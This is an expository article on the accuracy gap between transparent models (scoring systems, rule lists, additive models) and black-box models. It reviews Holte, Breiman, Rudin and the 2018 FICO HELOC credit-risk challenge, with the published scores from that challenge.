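# Do transparent models predict as accurately as black-box models? The empirical evidence

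## Transparent and black-box models, and how their accuracy is measured

A predictive model is a procedure that turns known facts about a case into a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a tumour is malignant. Usually a computer builds the procedure from past cases with known outcomes. A *transparent model*, also called an interpretable model, is one whose whole calculation, from meaningful inputs to output, a person can read and follow. Some are short enough to fit on an index card. A *black-box model* is one whose calculation is too large or complex for a person to trace from input to output. It may contain thousands of decision trees or hundreds of millions of numerical weights.

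A lender or a hospital may want a transparent model because staff can check it for mistakes and the people it affects can contest the result. How much accuracy they lose by choosing one, if any, is an empirical question. The *accuracy gap* is the best black-box score minus the best transparent score on the same data and measure, with the subtraction reversed for measures where lower is better. The debate about this gap is old. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, criticized statisticians for relying almost entirely on models that assume a particular random process behind the data. He argued that algorithmic models, which treat the process as unknown, could be more accurate.

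### One applicant, five transparent models

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. The applicant spends 40% of income on debt payments, has made two late payments in the past two years, and has had a credit account for six years at most. All the weights, points and percentages for this applicant are illustrative.

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

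log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

The x's are the inputs, and the b's are numbers fitted to past cases. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. With a starting value of −3.0 and weights of 0.03 per percentage point of debt, 0.6 per late payment and −0.1 per year of credit history, the applicant's log-odds are −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.6 = −1.2. That converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. One more late payment would add 0.6 to any applicant's log-odds, however many came before. Modellers often relax this restriction by dividing an input into bands and giving each band its own weight. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, does this in its credit models and cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression.

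A scoring system replaces the weights with small whole numbers. Suppose it gives 2 points for any late payment, 2 more if there are at least three, 1 point for debt payments above 35% of income, and −2 for an account at least ten years old. The applicant has 3 points, which a printed table converts to 23% (2 points would be 14%, and 4 points 35%). Doctors use such scores without a computer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes one for sleep apnea: 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if it is at least 40, and −6 for women. A total above 1 is a positive screen, so a 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index below 30 scores 2 and screens positive.

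A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. For example:

- If there are three or more late payments, the risk is 55%.
- Otherwise, if debt payments exceed 35% of income and the oldest account is under eight years old, the risk is 30%.
- Otherwise, the risk is 6%.

The applicant misses the rule on late payments, meets the one on debt and account age, and gets 30%. That rule contains an *interaction*: the effect of debt depends on the age of the account. The logistic regression above has no way to express this, because each input adds its own amount regardless of the others. (Computer scientists have algorithms that search for the best possible rule list of a given length.)

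A small decision tree might first split applicants by whether they have more than one late payment. It then splits those who do by whether their debt payments exceed 45% of income, and the rest by account age. The applicant in our example ends in a leaf where 26 of every 100 past applicants defaulted. As Rudin and colleagues point out, a rule list is a one-sided tree, and anyone can rewrite a tree as a rule list with one rule per leaf.

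An additive model keeps the adding-up of logistic regression but swaps each straight line for a curve, and may include a few terms for pairs of inputs:

log-odds = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The curve for late payments might climb steeply from zero to two and then level off. The best-known modern model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves out of many small trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) explain in *InterpretML* that each curve serves as a lookup table when the model makes a prediction. For the applicant, the starting value is −2.0, debt adds 0.3, late payments add 0.7, account age adds 0.1, and the pair term for debt and late payments adds 0.1. The sum is −0.8, which converts to a probability of 31%. A person can plot each curve and draw each pair term as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case with straight lines and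 no pair terms, and a scoring system is the case where each curve is a staircase with a few whole-number steps.

So the same applicant's estimated risk of default is 23%, 30%, 26% or 31%, depending on the model. One outcome can't show which estimate is best, because the applicant will either default or repay. Comparing the models requires the outcomes of many applicants and a measure of accuracy.

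### How the black boxes compute a prediction

A random forest averages the estimates of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is built from a random resample of the past applicants and can use only a random selection of the inputs at each split. A person could follow any one of the trees, but the average of 500 deep trees has no comparably short description.

Gradient boosting adds small trees one after another, each fitted to the remaining errors of the earlier ones. *XGBoost* (2016), which describes a widely used implementation, gives the final prediction as the sum of the scores from all the trees. With 1,000 trees, the applicant reaches 1,000 leaves, and each adds a small amount to the log-odds. Each step is simple arithmetic, but most of these amounts depend on several inputs at once, so they cannot be combined into one curve per input as they can in an EBM.

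A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Even with only three inputs, a network with two layers of 100 units and a single output has 10,601 parameters. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) attributes the difficulty of understanding such networks to recursion, since each layer's output is the next layer's input and the intermediate quantities have no names.

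A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables of data. The lender gives it the past applicants, their outcomes and the new applicant together, and the network returns the probability in a single pass, without being fitted to the loan records (*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, 2026). These models are now the leading black boxes on ordinary tables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's technical report, describes a model with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million training rows. The TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first of 89 methods on the public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues set up in *TabArena* (2025). To follow one of these models' predictions, a person would have to trace both the network's weights and the influence of every past row. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues, in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization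 Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), note that researchers have studied the mechanics relatively little. They believe that such models mostly find relevant past rows and combine their outcomes. If they are right, that explains the general method, but not which rows affected this applicant's prediction, or how much.

### Transparency comes in degrees

Sorting the families this way is partly convention, as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) acknowledges. There is no agreed definition of an interpretable model. But according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), people generally accept that rules, scores, regressions and trees are comprehensible as long as they have few parameters.

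A model's transparency therefore depends on its size as much as its family. Lipton asks whether a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time and, separately, whether each part of the model has a plain meaning. The three-input logistic regression passes both tests. With 5,000 inputs, it would take too long to work through, and Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. An EBM with thirty curves and twenty heat maps is partly transparent, because a person can read each piece but can't keep the whole model in mind. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, class EBMs as models that people understand part by part. They also limit their decision trees to six levels, because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. The size limit a researcher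 sets for "transparent" models affects the accuracy gap, because bigger models can usually fit the data more closely.

A readable formula also needs readable inputs. If the applicant's three inputs were unlabelled outputs from another program, called v1, v2 and v3, the logistic regression would look just as simple but would not explain the loan decision. Tables and images therefore pose very different problems. In *tabular data*, each column is a named quantity such as age or income, whereas a single pixel, as Rudin and colleagues observe, is not useful on its own.

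"Black box" also commonly means a formula that its owner keeps secret, and Rudin uses the term in both senses. A secret formula is not necessarily complex and may be only three lines long.

### Measures of accuracy

Five applicants are enough to show how the common measures work. Model B's probabilities are Model A's divided by 100.

| | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | defaulted | 0.60 | 0.006 |
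| Applicant 2 | defaulted | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Applicant 3 | repaid | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Applicant 4 | repaid | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Applicant 5 | repaid | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy, cut-off 0.5 | | 80% | 60% |
| AUC | | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average log loss | | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| Expected defaults (actual: 2) | | 1.6 | 0.016 |

*Accuracy*, in the narrow sense, is the share of cases a model puts on the right side of a cut-off. Model A gets four of five right. Model B predicts that everyone will repay and gets 60% right, because 60% of them did. If only 5% of applicants default, a model can score 95% by ignoring its inputs and predicting that everyone will repay.

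*AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a defaulter, above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The applicants form six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. Model A orders every pair correctly except one, where it places applicant 2 below applicant 3, so its AUC is 5/6. Model B ranks the applicants in the same order, so it has the same AUC, although a lender who believed its probabilities would approve everybody.

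Model B lacks *calibration*. A model is well calibrated if, of every 100 people it gives a 20% risk, about 20 default. *Log loss* is sensitive to both ranking and calibration. For each case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. A defaulter with a predicted risk of 0.60 has a log loss of 0.51, while one with a predicted risk of 0.006 has a log loss of 5.12, so confident mistakes weigh most heavily in the average.

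Real models can also rank well but be badly calibrated. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.911, yet there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Adjusting the probabilities without changing their order left AUC at 0.911 and lowered average log loss from about 0.41 to 0.38. But accuracy at the 10% cut-off that doctors often use fell from 79% to 69%, because the corrected probabilities put more women with benign tumours above the cut-off. Doctors who use that cut-off accept up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer they treat, whereas accuracy counts a needless operation and a missed cancer equally. A comparison that reports accuracy alone can therefore favour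 the model with the worse probabilities.

When a model predicts a number rather than a category, the usual measure of accuracy is *RMSE*, root mean squared error. If a model's forecasts of the loss on three bad loans are off by $100, $100 and $400, the mean of the squared errors is 60,000 and the RMSE is about $245. This is higher than the average error of $200 because squaring gives the largest error extra weight.

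Benchmarks also commonly report R² and Elo. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, and a perfect score is 1. Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, summarises how often one method beats another across datasets, but not by how much. On TabArena, a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten wins for every loss.

### Test data, cross-validation and tuning

A tree with one leaf for every past applicant reproduces all the past outcomes but may be useless for predicting the next applicant's. Researchers therefore hold back some cases, the *test data*, and score the model only on those. Even a small tree can be noticeably less accurate on the test data. One 16-leaf tree that Rudin and colleagues show was right on 75.7% of the cases used to build it and 69.4% of the test cases.

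A single test set may by chance be unusually easy or hard to predict, so researchers often use *cross-validation*. In the four-fold version, they divide the data into quarters, use each quarter once as the test set, and combine the four scores.

Most methods also have *hyperparameters*, settings that someone must fix before fitting, such as the depth of a tree or the number of trees in a boosted model. *Tuning* means trying many settings and keeping the best, and it must be done on cases outside the test set. If 200 settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 85% on 500 test cases by luck alone. In practice, different settings make many of the same errors, so the overestimate is smaller but still present. Billa and colleagues therefore split each fold into 50% for fitting, 25% for choosing among up to 50 settings, and 25% for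 the final test.

In TabArena, Erickson and colleagues use 30 test splits for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and nine for larger ones. Within each training portion, they try most methods with a default setting and 200 random ones, and use eight-fold cross-validation to choose the best setting. They score predictions by AUC when there are two possible outcomes, log loss when there are more, and RMSE when the outcome is a number.

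Testing on a random split assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, because the training and test rows come from the same pool. A stricter check uses cases from another place or period. ADNEX was built on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women in the test came from 2015 to 2019. Even a score from a stricter check has a margin of error. The 95% interval around ADNEX's AUC ran from 0.894 to 0.927, and the AUCs of two equally good models tested on separate groups of that size could easily differ by 0.01. Testing both models on the same people removes much of that noise.

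## What the claim of equal accuracy says, in its weaker and stronger forms

When researchers score two models on the same test cases, the accuracy gap for that dataset is simply a number. The disagreement is about how far such results extend to other problems, and it is not over: *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the very existence of a trade-off as "contentious in the literature". Part of the trouble is that people run several claims together. The *parity claim* is the claim that a transparent model can match the best black box on a given kind of problem. It has three versions, and a policy proposal often comes with them:

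- Occasional parity: on some datasets, a transparent model ties with the best black box.
- Tabular parity: such ties are the usual case on tabular data with meaningful inputs.
- Image parity: transparent models can match black boxes on images too.
- The burden-of-proof rule: nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless no equally accurate transparent model exists.

### What would refute each claim

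The claim that transparent models sometimes predict as accurately as black-box models is very hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that black-box models clearly win on every dataset. One well-run comparison that ends in a tie is enough to prove the claim, and the 2018 FICO challenge on credit risk is a well-known candidate.

Tabular parity is a claim about how often transparent models match black boxes on tabular data, so no single dataset can settle it. It would be false if the best black box won by more than a margin fixed in advance on most datasets in a large, varied collection that researchers had chosen without knowing the results. The choice of margin can decide the outcome. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and treats the difference as a real loss in performance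 due to interpretability. If any gap below 0.02 counts as a tie, the same result supports parity.

Researchers can prove that an accurate transparent model exists by finding one that matches the black-box model's accuracy. If they don't find one, a defender of equal accuracy can always reply that a better search would have succeeded. The claim is therefore testable only if it concerns models that people can find with existing software and a reasonable amount of work.

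The claim of equal accuracy on images would be false if every transparent model remained much less accurate than the best neural network on standard image tasks. Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as a transparent image model, which is much less obvious than it is for models of tabular data.

The burden-of-proof rule is a policy, so accuracy scores can't refute it, but they do determine how much it would change. The more often transparent models match black boxes in accuracy, the more black boxes the rule would forbid, from almost none if ties are very rare to most if ties are nearly universal. A critic could also argue that looking for a transparent model isn't worth the effort, or that a black box with a good explanation attached serves people equally well.

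### Holte's one-rule classifiers

Evidence that simple models can predict well is older than most of today's black-box models. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested a program called 1R, which predicts from a single input. For each input, 1R makes a rule that predicts the most common outcome for each value, or for each range of values if the input is numerical. It then keeps the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. A lender's rule, for example, might predict default for anyone with two or more late payments and repayment for everyone else.

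Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program for building decision trees, on 16 datasets that machine learning researchers commonly used. He trained both programs on two-thirds of the cases, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results of 25 random splits. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average, or 3.1 points without the two datasets on chess endgames and soybean diseases. 1R identified the party of 435 members of Congress from one vote with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for C4, which could use their other recorded votes too. On the chess endgames, 1R was 67.6% accurate and C4 was 99.2% accurate.

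The experiment compared a very simple transparent model with a somewhat larger one, not with a black box. C4's trees used an average of 2.3 inputs to classify a case, so many of them were transparent too. Some of the small gaps in accuracy also look bigger as error rates. On a thyroid dataset, 1R was right 97.2% of the time and C4 99.1%, so 1R made about three times as many mistakes. Holte also acknowledged that some real problems are hard, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids. He still concluded that anyone who prefers a more complex rule should be able to justify it by a corresponding gain in accuracy, which is an early form of the burden-of-proof rule.

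### Breiman's Occam dilemma

Breiman (2001) took the opposite view, writing that accuracy and simplicity are "in conflict" in prediction. He called this the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are better. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

His main evidence was a comparison of forests with single trees on ten datasets. These are five of the results, as the percentage of test cases that each method got wrong:

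| | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Breast cancer | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Glass | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Letters | 3.4 | 12.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2 | 17.1 |

The forest was more accurate on all ten datasets. Its largest lead was on the digits, where the inputs are the grey levels of 256 pixels, so the claim that transparent models match black boxes on tabular data doesn't cover that case. But the forest was also clearly better on the breast cancer and glass datasets, which are small tables with nine inputs each.

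Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a prominent defender of parity, objects in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the single trees in this comparison came from CART. CART is a 1984 program that builds a tree by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree overall, so a more accurate tree may exist that it didn't find. Breiman's table also has no additive models. It is good evidence that forests beat CART, but much weaker evidence about transparent models in general.

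Another of Breiman's examples is more ambiguous than it first appears. He predicted the survival of 155 hepatitis patients from 19 inputs, and logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4%, compared with 12.3% for a random forest. He found that one input carried most of the information. With that input alone, logistic regression had an error rate of 15.7%, and a forest 14.3%. A forest with one input amounts to a single curve, which anyone can plot and read. Its error rate was two points higher than that of the forest with all 19 inputs, a difference of about three patients.

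Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), objected in a comment published with Breiman's article. According to Rudin, Hoadley reported that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same test sample. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Both men accepted that a transparent model could sometimes match a black-box model, but they disagreed about whether this was usual.

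### A chart without data

In 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The announcement, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability but gives no measurements. A day later, in slides with the same title, the programme's manager plotted accuracy against explainability (Gunning, 2016). The chart shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. The axes have no numbers, and the points do not come from any dataset.

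Gunning marked the chart "notional" and never presented it as a result. Gunning and Aha used the same word when they reprinted it in 2019 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, and they softened the claim by writing that there "seems to be" a tension. The chart shows what the programme's managers expected and is not evidence for either side.

### Rudin's case for parity, and how it has changed

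Rudin used DARPA's chart as an example of blind belief in the trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin wrote that it is "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The word "necessarily" makes this a modest claim, since occasional parity is enough to establish it. The article also defends tabular parity, saying that on problems with "structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers and much simpler ones. Rudin adds that this holds after preprocessing, when an analyst cleans the data and constructs useful inputs. If preprocessing takes weeks of expert work, the simple model still matches the complex one, but on the prepared data rather than the raw table.

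The article makes a more cautious claim about images. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in computer vision, but argued that researchers could build "some forms of interpretability" into the networks without losing accuracy. Her example was a prototype network, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities.

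Rudin made a stronger claim in a 2021 talk, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* She dropped the "necessarily" and called the trade-off a myth. Her last slide reads "We don't need a black box", and she wrote in her slides that even in computer vision people can build interpretable models "at the same accuracy as a black box deep neural network".

The claim of equal accuracy on images should be kept separate from the claim about tables for two reasons. First, a prototype network is an ordinary deep network with an extra layer at the end. A person can follow the final sum of similarities, but not the many layers that determine what counts as similar, so the model as a whole isn't transparent. Second, in the earlier article, Rudin compared prototype networks with the black boxes they were derived from, which may not be the best available. The evidence on classifying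 images from raw pixels has to meet both objections.

More recently, Rudin has tied the claim of equal accuracy to *noisy* problems, in which cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Predicting loan default is noisy because two applicants with the same records may behave differently, whereas identical photographs always give the same answer to whether they contain a chair. Rudin now writes that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language but have made little difference on many noisy problems. This doesn't contradict the 2021 slides, since a prototype network is itself a complex neural network, but the emphasis has moved back to tabular data.

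Restricting the claim to noisy problems makes equal accuracy on tabular data more plausible. But defenders could then dismiss any case where a black-box model is more accurate by saying that the problem wasn't noisy enough. A fair test therefore needs an estimate of the noise that doesn't depend on the accuracy gap between the models.

### Whether any application needs a black box

The claim that no application has turned out to need a black box also has a source in *Stop Explaining*, where it is narrower. Rudin allowed that some high-stakes decisions might require a complete black box, but wrote, "I have not encountered such an application". She was describing her own projects in healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk, where outcomes are often noisy and much of the data fits in tables. Her experience is relevant, but it is not a survey of applications and provides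 little evidence about fields in which she had not worked. Later in the article, she wrote that her optimism depended on defining interpretability broadly and adapting the definition to each field.

### The premises of the burden-of-proof rule

Rudin first described the rule as a possible mandate for certain high-stakes decisions, under which a company could not deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. She also suggested a weaker version that would only make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The weaker version is more practical because anyone can comply by trying a few methods and publishing the scores, without having to prove that no equally accurate transparent model exists, which is impossible.

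Her argument for putting the burden of proof on black boxes relies on the premises that they are harder to check, that explanations don't fix this, and that accurate transparent models are common and affordable. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

Rudin's example of the harm from complicated models is a re-arrest score used in US courts, which requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, most forms will contain at least one error. But an additive model with 130 inputs would have just as many typing errors, so the example is an argument for fewer inputs. Experiments could test more directly whether transparency helps people catch errors, by giving some people a transparent model and others a black box and counting how many planted errors each group catches.

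Rudin argues that a model that explains a black box by imitating it must sometimes be wrong about it, since a perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary. Researchers can measure how often the two disagree. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns the explanations into predictors. On its datasets, these were only slightly less accurate than the black box, and the paper concludes that its results "lean the other way" from Rudin's position. This is a reason to doubt that explanations lose much useful information, but it doesn't show that they describe the black box's actual calculation, because two models can make similar predictions from different inputs.

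The question of tabular parity is whether accurate transparent models are common, and benchmarks on many datasets are the best evidence. Rudin also expects such models on theoretical grounds, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple.

Accuracy scores don't show how much work it took to find an accurate interpretable model. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take significant computing time and expertise, but replies that a flawed high-stakes model does more harm. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency, where a more efficient model takes less specialist labour to set up. Weighing that trade-off would require records of the hours teams spent on each kind of model.

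Rudin also argues that the effort of building a transparent model can lead to better accuracy. While predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, her team found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team discovered mistakes in the data by reading the models, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. This is a good reason to fit a transparent model early in a project but a weaker reason to deploy one, because the team could have trained a black box on the corrected data too. No second team worked only with black boxes, so we can't tell from this project how many of the same mistakes such a team would have caught.

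## The 2018 FICO challenge on credit risk

In December 2017 FICO announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, with Google and five universities as partners. The company released a new set of real, anonymous applications for home-equity credit, which lets people borrow against the value of their house. According to Quartz (2017), in *FICO is running a competition with Google*, the applicants wanted credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000. Rudin's team at Duke entered a transparent model, and the result became one of her main exhibits. In 2019 she and the historian Joanna Radin built an essay around it, *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*

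### What FICO asked for and how it judged the entries

FICO wanted models that were both accurate and explainable. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) list the requirements in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, which describes Duke's entry. Teams had to explain the model as a whole and its individual predictions. For several inputs, the predicted risk could move in only one direction as the input rose. The guidelines did not clearly require a readable model, so a team could train a black box and attach explanations to it. Chen and colleagues doubted that a lender would want to publish a readable model, since it might prefer to keep a "secret sauce". They suspected that their entry served FICO's customers more than FICO.

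IBM won first prize with the highest score in a test of explanations. The score depended on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but could not see the model's prediction, and on how long that person needed to work through them. Gomez and Holter present the second-place entry from New York University, an interactive display of the reasons behind each decision, in *Fico-Challenge*. Duke received a separate FICO Recognition Award. The prizes therefore do not rank the entries by accuracy, and the evidence on accuracy comes from the teams' own papers and from later work on the same data.

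### The HELOC dataset

The dataset, usually called HELOC after "home equity line of credit", covers 10,459 people. It has 23 numerical inputs from credit-bureau records, such as the months since a person opened their oldest account, the percentage of accounts on which they have never been late, and their revolving balance as a share of their credit limit. One input, the External Risk Estimate, is a summary of several risk markers. The outcome is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the first 24 months.

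About half of the applicants fell seriously behind on their payments, far more than a lender would normally expect. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the Duke team's longer paper, explains that the applicants had already been screened for being at risk, by a rule that FICO did not publish. The near-even split makes accuracy easier to interpret, because a model that ignores its inputs gets only about 50% right. But the screening left out many of the easy cases, such as people with spotless records and ample income.

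Missing values have the code −9 if there is no credit-bureau record, −8 if there are no usable accounts or inquiries, and −7 if the input doesn't apply. For instance, someone who has never been late with a payment has a −7 for "months since most recent delinquency", which is a sign of good credit. A logistic regression that used this −7 as an ordinary number would treat it as a delinquency more recent than today, so analysts usually give each code its own yes/no input. IBM's team dropped the 588 people whose entries were all missing, which left 9,871.

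### Duke's two-layer additive risk model

The Duke model first converts each input into points with a step function. For the External Risk Estimate, where higher is better, the algorithm chose cuts at 64, 71, 76 and 81 because those splits best separated defaulters from repayers. An applicant gets 0.782 points for being below 64, 0.748 for being below 71, 0.595 for being below 76 and 0.768 for being below 81. Everyone with a recorded value also gets −1.094. An applicant with an estimate of 33 is below all four cuts and gets 1.799 points in total, while one with 73 is below only the last two and gets 0.269. The fitting procedure doesn't allow negative points at the cuts, so a worse estimate can never lower the predicted risk, which meets FICO's requirement about direction.

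Next, the model groups the 23 inputs into ten *subscales* of one to four related inputs. Three inputs about the age of a person's accounts form one subscale, for example. Each subscale is a small logistic regression that predicts default from its own inputs alone:

rₖ = σ(bₖ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here fⱼ is the step function for input j, bₖ is a constant, and the sum covers only the inputs in subscale k. The External Risk Estimate is the only input in its subscale, where 1.799 points translate to an 81.9% risk of default.

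A final logistic regression combines the ten probabilities:

r = σ(b + Σ αₖrₖ), with every αₖ at least zero

For one demonstration applicant, the subscale on late payments contributes 1.973 points to the final sum and the one on account age contributes 1.947. With the other eight subscales and the constant, the predicted risk is 95.2%. Chen and colleagues put the whole calculation in an interactive display, where a user can click on a subscale to see its points. They also generated short summaries that hold for every matching case in the data. According to one, the model predicts high risk for all 700 people with an External Risk Estimate of at most 63 and revolving balances of at least 73% of their limit.

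The model is structured like a small neural network with most of its connections removed. Nobody could memorise all 23 step functions, but a person can follow each part of the calculation, so the model is transparent piece by piece, as an EBM is.

### IBM's rule set

IBM's entry was much smaller. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, print a version that predicts repayment for anyone who meets either of two rules:

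- at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an External Risk Estimate of at least 70, and revolving balances of at most 63% of the limit
- at most 22 satisfactory accounts, an External Risk Estimate of at least 76, and revolving balances of at most 78% of the limit

An applicant who satisfies at least one rule in the rule set counts as a good risk, and everyone else counts as a bad risk. Unlike the rules in a rule list, these rules have no order.

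The hard part is finding good rules. IBM's team cut each input at its deciles, the nine values that divide the applicants into ten equal groups. With 23 inputs, that gives roughly 400 conditions of the form "at most this value" or "more than this value", and more than ten million ways to combine three of them. To search for good rules, the team used *column generation*, a technique for optimisation problems with too many options to list.

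The algorithm starts with a handful of candidate rules and picks the combination with the lowest loss on the training data. The loss is one for each repayer whom no rule covers, plus one for each rule that a defaulter satisfies. A defaulter who satisfies both rules counts twice, so the loss can exceed the number of mistakes, but it is easier to minimise. The algorithm also limits the combination's total complexity, where each rule counts as one plus its number of conditions. The two rules above total eight.

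To find out which new rule would help, the algorithm temporarily allows fractions of rules, which turns the task into a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. The solution attaches a price μᵢ to each repayer i, roughly the amount by which the loss would fall if a new rule covered that person. It also gives a price λ for each unit of complexity. A second optimisation then searches for the rule with the lowest value of

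(defaulters covered) − (sum of μᵢ over repayers covered) + λ × (complexity of the rule)

If the value is negative, the rule may reduce the loss, so the algorithm adds it to the candidates and solves the linear program again. When it finds no more such rules, or runs out of time, it picks the best combination of whole rules from the candidates.

On small datasets, Dash and colleagues could sometimes prove that no better rule set of the permitted size existed for the training data. They couldn't do so for larger datasets, including HELOC, because they stopped each search for a new rule after 30 or 45 seconds. Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, therefore describe the method as a fast heuristic without a certificate of optimality. A somewhat more accurate rule set of the same size may exist.

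### The published scores

The Duke team compared its model with a range of others by ten-fold cross-validation. It ran most methods twice, once on the 23 original inputs and once on the yes/no inputs that its staircases are made of ("below 64", "below 71" and so on). These are some of the results in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*:

| | Accuracy, step inputs | AUC, step inputs | Accuracy, original inputs | AUC, original inputs |
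|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 | | |
| Single-layer additive model | 73.6% | 0.805 | | |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 | 69.9% | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 | 68.4% | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 | 67.9% | 0.744 |

Rudin usually quotes an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806 for the Duke model, against about 73% and 0.80 for the best black boxes. The Duke model was therefore slightly ahead, by 0.6 percentage points in accuracy and 0.006 in AUC. Scores varied by about 0.02 between folds, so it is sensible to treat the result as a tie.

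XGBoost and the neural network got that close only with Duke's step inputs, and did worse on the original columns. Logistic regression improved too, with its AUC rising from 0.771 to 0.801 when it could fit step functions instead of straight lines, so nonlinear effects evidently matter in this data. Interactions seem to matter little, because the single-layer model only adds up the step functions and still matched XGBoost, which can combine inputs freely. The ten subscales added only 0.001 to the AUC, so their main benefit is making the model easier to understand.

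In IBM's paper, the rule sets from column generation averaged 71.7% accuracy, and a random forest reached 73.1%. That difference of 1.4 percentage points means the rule sets made 14 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the black box. Whether this counts as a tie depends on the margin allowed, but it is a small loss for a model that uses three of the 23 inputs. RIPPER, an older rule-learning program, reached 71.8%, but its rule sets were more than six times as complex as those from column generation.

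Rudin's slides list the IBM model's accuracy as 71.8% and its AUC as only 0.62, but that AUC can't be right for the model's yes/no answers. The model puts applicants into two groups, and AUC counts a defaulter and a repayer in the same group as half correct. Its AUC is therefore the average of the share of defaulters it flags and the share of repayers it clears. With equal numbers of defaulters and repayers, that average equals the accuracy. A model could have an accuracy of 71.8% and an AUC of 0.62 only if at least 60% of the applicants belonged to one class, and in HELOC the classes are nearly even. The longer Duke paper has a similar AUC, 0.621, next to an accuracy of 71.1%. The main results in IBM's paper are accuracies, so they don't include a corrected AUC, but by this arithmetic it must be about 0.72.

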